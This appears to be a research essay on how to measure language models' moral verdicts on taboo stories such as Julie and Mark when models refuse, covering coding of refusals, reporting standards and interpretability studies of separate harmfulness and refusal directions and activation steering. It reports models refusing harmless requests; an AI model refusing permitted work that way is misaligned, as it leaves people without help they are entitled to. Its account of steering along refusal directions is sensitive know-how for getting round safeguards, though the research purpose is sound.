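Suppose a model condemns the siblings in 75% of answered runs with the original wording and 60% with the clinical wording, while its refusal rate falls from 50% to 5%. Condemnation could have dropped because the model had been refusing in runs where it would have given a tolerant verdict, or because the clinical wording makes the act seem less wrong. To find out which, the researcher can show both versions to people and ask how wrong the act was, whether anybody was likely to suffer, and whether they believed the story.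 If people's ratings are also lower for the clinical version, the new wording has changed the story.

The eaten-pet story also needs a clinical version. Otherwise the researcher would be comparing a clinical sexual story with an everyday non-sexual one, and could mistake the effect of style for a difference in moral judgment.

### Is a pressed answer truer than a refusal?

If a model would normally decline to take a side, an answer it gives only when told to choose may reflect the instructions more than the model. This objection applies to every tool that reduces refusals. Röttger and colleagues raise it against forced choice, and their results support it, since the answers changed with the method. On this view, the refusal is the model's real behavior and there is no truer verdict behind it.

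The usual reply is that agreement between different methods is evidence. A rating scale, a pair of opposite yes-or-no questions and a free-text answer have different weaknesses, so if all three give the same verdict on the siblings, no single weakness is likely to explain it. Himmelreich adopts this reasoning but treats a stable disposition as a hypothesis, and accepts that a model may construct a new answer for each prompt.

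Huang's results are the best support for the reply, because ratings, balanced yes-or-no answers and transcribed free text were highly correlated across 18 dilemmas. But a high correlation only means that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly. One method could still produce a condemnation rate 20 points higher than another for every dilemma, so a claim about the rate itself also requires the methods to agree on the level.

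The reply is also weakest for the stories that matter most here. Huang's models answered those 18 dilemmas freely, but when a model refuses a story in every format, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the two about a vet, there are no verdicts to compare. If a model discusses the sibling story in at least some unforced runs, and those verdicts match its forced ones, the forced answers deserve some trust. If it gives a verdict only when the prompt forbids anything else, the result applies only to that prompt, so it is sensible to follow Röttger and colleagues' advice and limit claims to the setting tested.

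### What to report

Two studies can interpret the same refusal in opposite ways. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, counts any refusal or unreadable reply as a choice of the scenario's default outcome, on the grounds that inaction has foreseeable consequences. A refusal in the footbridge dilemma therefore counts as a decision not to push. This rule makes some sense for a system that has to act, but none for the Julie and Mark vignette, in which the siblings have already slept together and a refusal can't change what happened.

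*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model itself says that it can't, won't or isn't allowed to do what the prompt asked. A disclaimer alone doesn't count, but a refusal followed by an answer does. The study found that judges from three model families agreed on one model's replies, but it didn't repeat this check for the other seven models.

Raw replies matter because software can misclassify answers as non-answers. Huang's strict software failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 yes-or-no replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. In 2,399 of them, the model had answered, but put the answer in bold or italics with a period inside the formatting marks. The software read a larger share of the replies to dilemmas on which the model held a stronger position, so dropping the unread replies would have biased the results. Huang could recover the answers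 because the original text had been saved.

A study of taboo stories should report at least the following:

- the number of runs for each story, task and model, with separate counts of refused, blocked, undecided and wrongly formatted replies
- every raw reply, including those from attempts that the researcher repeated or discarded
- the error code or stop code for each reply, and any code that identifies the system behind it
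- the filter settings, and whether the requests went through an API or a website
- the model version, the reasoning setting and the date of each run
- every prompt the researcher tried, including the ones that don't appear in the main results
- the coding rules, the results of a check by human readers, and the number of replies that a model judge refused to code
- the lowest and highest possible condemnation rates, next to the answered-only rate

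## What the model's internal states show

Behavioral controls such as the crossed design can show what triggers a refusal, but a refused run still contains no verdict. With an open model, whose developer has released its weights, researchers can also examine the calculations that come before the reply. If those calculations include a judgment of Julie and Mark, researchers might be able to read it even when the model writes "I can't discuss this."

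### Reading a concept as a direction

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, with 4,096 per token in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To find out whether these numbers carry information about harmfulness, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from "harmless" to "harmful".

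Suppose the list had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). The direction is then (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new request at (4, 7) lies three quarters of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one along this direction, so the researcher would read it as probably harmful.

A reading of a model's internal states is only a correlation, and it can come from any difference between the two groups of texts being compared. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that the requests in a standard harmful set all ended in a full stop, while those in a standard harmless set usually didn't. Punctuation alone could separate the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before taking any readings. Similarly, a "wrongness" direction built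 from incest stories and cake recipes might detect only sexual content.

In a causal test, researchers shift the activations along the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Shifting them along a direction that tracked only full stops shouldn't change the model's answer to a question about harm. If the answer does change, the model probably uses the information that the direction carries.

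### Represented as harmless, refused anyway

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in chat models' internal activations largely controlled whether they refused. Strengthening it made them refuse even harmless instructions. Many researchers then assumed that high activation along this direction meant the model had recognized a request as harmful.

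Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few tokens of its own. They then looked at the requests that the models had handled wrongly, and checked which correctly handled group each one resembled:

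| Request | Closest group at the end of the request | Closest group at the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests that the model answered | Harmful requests that the model refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that the model answered |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless requests that the model refused therefore grouped with other harmless requests at the earlier position. Zhao and colleagues call this the model's "belief", but they measured which group a request's activations were closer to.

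The directions they found at the two positions had little in common. Their similarity was only about 0.1 for Llama 2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Shifting the activations along either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. These are two examples from Zhao and colleagues:

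| Request | Normal answer | After a shift in harmfulness | After a shift toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (shifted toward harmful) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (shifted toward harmless) | No |

Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, which is good evidence that this direction affects how the model classifies a request. The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is both the right answer for the cake and a natural word for refusing. Shifting along the refusal direction also produced "No" for the bomb, so it may favor that word whatever the question. The result counts against the idea that the refusal direction makes requests look harmful, since the cake answer would then have changed to "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of the cake stayed the same.

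A harmfulness reading taken at the last token of a request may partly reflect which word or symbol the request happens to end with. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that this token explained the harmfulness readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Zhao's causal test makes this less of a concern for their own direction, because a marker for the final word would be unlikely to reverse answers about harm.

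Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models supports treating harmfulness and refusal as separate signals. It included base models, chat models, and altered versions that no longer refused. On average, the best direction scored a harmful request above a harmless one in about 98% of pairs, and removing refusal hardly changed this. But two ways of reading the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart, so there may be no single harmfulness direction. Later work such as *HARC* (2026) also treats the two signals as separable.

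*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. This may be the paper's most relevant result for sexual stories, because a harmfulness direction built from requests about weapons could work poorly for a question about incest, even if the refusal direction worked well for both.

### Moral language as a style of refusal

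Refusals can also differ internally in ways that affect their wording. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, using three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. One set covered "inappropriate topics", which is closer to a taboo story than bomb-making is. Others covered hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2, two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated.

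All 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. When the researchers shifted Gemma strongly along the "inappropriate topics" direction, it refused all 100 harmless test prompts, half of which it had previously answered. The wording of the refusals differed, however. Directions from the collection that included inappropriate topics and hate speech produced refusals full of moral judgments or professional disclaimers, while directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

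The harmless prompts had not changed, so the moral language must have come from the shift in activations. Kim and Kim's work on training replies that combine refusal with condemnation suggests how a model could learn this style. Coding replies by looking for moral words can therefore mislead. A model that refuses to discuss Julie and Mark may use the word "inappropriate" as part of the refusal, without separately assessing what the siblings did.

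### When the model reasons first

Models that reason before they answer complicate this account. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found three separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One tracked harmfulness before the model started reasoning, another tracked refusal, and the third tracked whether the written reasoning fitted the prompt.

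The refusal direction gave the cleanest separation in the readings but worked poorly for controlling the model. Shifting the activations along it made the model deliberate endlessly, and the study calls the direction "causally brittle". Shifts along the harmfulness direction had smoother effects, although strong ones damaged the model's general abilities. These tests show that it would have been premature to pick the refusal direction as the best explanation of the model's behavior from correlation alone.

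The study concludes that refusal in this model depends on an early signal of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides that signal. This is a case study of one model, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) also found that refusal depended on the written reasoning in a much smaller model. Measuring internal states at the end of the prompt can therefore miss a refusal that develops later. A similar dependence on written reasoning might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused Huang's two vet dilemmas under some reasoning settings but not another, though outside researchers can't inspect its activations to check.

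### Can sanctity be found inside a model?

Harmfulness is only one possible reason to condemn the siblings. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the five original moral foundations, including sanctity, in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, seven base models and the chat version of each.

The researchers expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenarios per foundation, mostly written by GPT-5 mini and checked by people. For each foundation, including sanctity, they built a direction by comparing its scenarios with scenarios about merely unconventional behavior. They then applied these directions to Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern.

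Every foundation was detectable in every base model. The gap between the readings for moral and non-moral posts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, with the largest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. These gaps are modest. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a moral post scored above a non-moral one in only 66% of pairs, averaged over the five foundations, compared with 50% by chance. The figures also come from whichever layer showed the largest gap, so they are somewhat higher than they would be for a layer chosen in advance.

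Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between sanctity and authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Moral foundations theory usually groups all three together. The separation suggests that these models represent degradation as something different from disobedience or disloyalty. It could also help researchers with the old dispute about Haidt's story of the siblings, by letting them check whether the story gives a high reading for sanctity, care, or both.

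Yu and colleagues also tested causation by shifting each model along each direction and measuring its answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell steadily with the size of the shift. In the Llama chat model, shifts of the same size moved sanctity answers more than four times as much as authority answers. However, these scores cover only the matching foundation, so they don't show that the sanctity direction affects only sanctity. A shift that made the model agree more with every moral statement would produce the same pattern.

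Even a sanctity direction that separates scenarios about degradation from scenarios about odd manners may detect only which moral concern a text raises, not whether the model judges the act wrong. An essay condemning the siblings and an essay defending them could both give high readings.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features. Across four models, only four of the features they list concern sanctity, and none of those is about sex. Their labels refer to disease and immunity, the praise of pious women, Christian teaching for children, and declining health in the modern world. But the researchers searched only every fourth layer and labeled the features from a sample of 50,000 web documents, so they could easily have missed a feature for sexual taboos.

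The study can't show how sanctity relates to refusal. Yu and colleagues calculated each answer from the probabilities of the five permitted ratings, so refusals couldn't appear in the results, and they didn't measure whether the shifts changed refusal rates.

### Does this apply to taboo stories?

The harmfulness of a request is separate from the wrongness of the act it describes. For example, "Was it wrong for the man to steal his neighbor's savings?" is a harmless question about a harmful act. If a model represents a question about Julie and Mark as harmless and still refuses it, that representation is evidence that the model classifies the question as safe to answer. It isn't evidence that the model would approve of what the siblings did.

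If a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, as Zhao's results suggest, a refusal doesn't establish even that the model has classified the question as harmful. Even if it has, concluding that the model considers the siblings' act wrong requires a further inference, which none of these experiments supports.

The model may also not have formed a verdict by the end of the prompt. It might reach one only as it writes or reasons, in which case a refusal would stop it before it made a judgment. Measuring wrongness in the model's internal states on a refused prompt would then show what it had represented about the story so far, which might not match the answer it would have reached.

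All of these studies used open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and outsiders can't take the same readings on Claude or Gemini. Internal readings can help explain refusals, but not replies blocked by a filter. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model never processes the story, so there are no activations to read. If it blocks the finished reply, the activations are the same as if the reply had arrived.

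### Reading the signals on Julie and Mark

An experiment could test the link directly by taking both readings on harmless sexual taboo vignettes and comparing them with the model's written verdicts. It would need an open chat model running on the researcher's own computer, with no outside filter, and could go like this:

1. Write about 50 versions of the sibling story that keep the same facts, and do the same for the eaten pet, the two unrelated adults and the stolen savings.
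2. Build a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from other requests, including some harmless ones that the model refuses.
3. Build a third direction for wrongness from pairs of non-sexual stories that differ in one fact, such as whether a man had permission to take his neighbor's money.
4. Ask for a verdict on every version, take all three readings, and code the reply for refusal and verdict separately.
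5. Among the versions that the model answers, check whether the wrongness readings match the written verdicts, and whether shifting the activations along that direction changes those verdicts.

The prompt needs different wordings because repeated runs of one wording start from essentially the same activations. The replies differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Running one wording 200 times would produce 200 replies but only one reading of the activations at the end of the prompt.

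If the wrongness direction passes the checks, the readings on the refused versions could be interpreted like this:

| Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Wrongness reading | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Similar to versions judged "not wrong" | The refusal hides a tolerant leaning |
| Low | High | Similar to versions judged "wrong" | The refusal hides a condemning leaning |
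| High | High | Either | The model treats the question itself as harmful |
| Low | Low | Either | The refusal develops later, perhaps during written reasoning |

The first two rows depend on the wrongness direction working equally well for refused and answered versions. The researcher can't fully check this assumption, which is similar to the one behind the answered-only rate. If the model refuses all 50 versions of the sibling story, there are no written verdicts on incest to compare with the readings. The most useful check would then be the story about two unrelated adults. If the model writes that they did nothing wrong but their wrongness reading is as high as the siblings', the direction is probably detecting sexual content.
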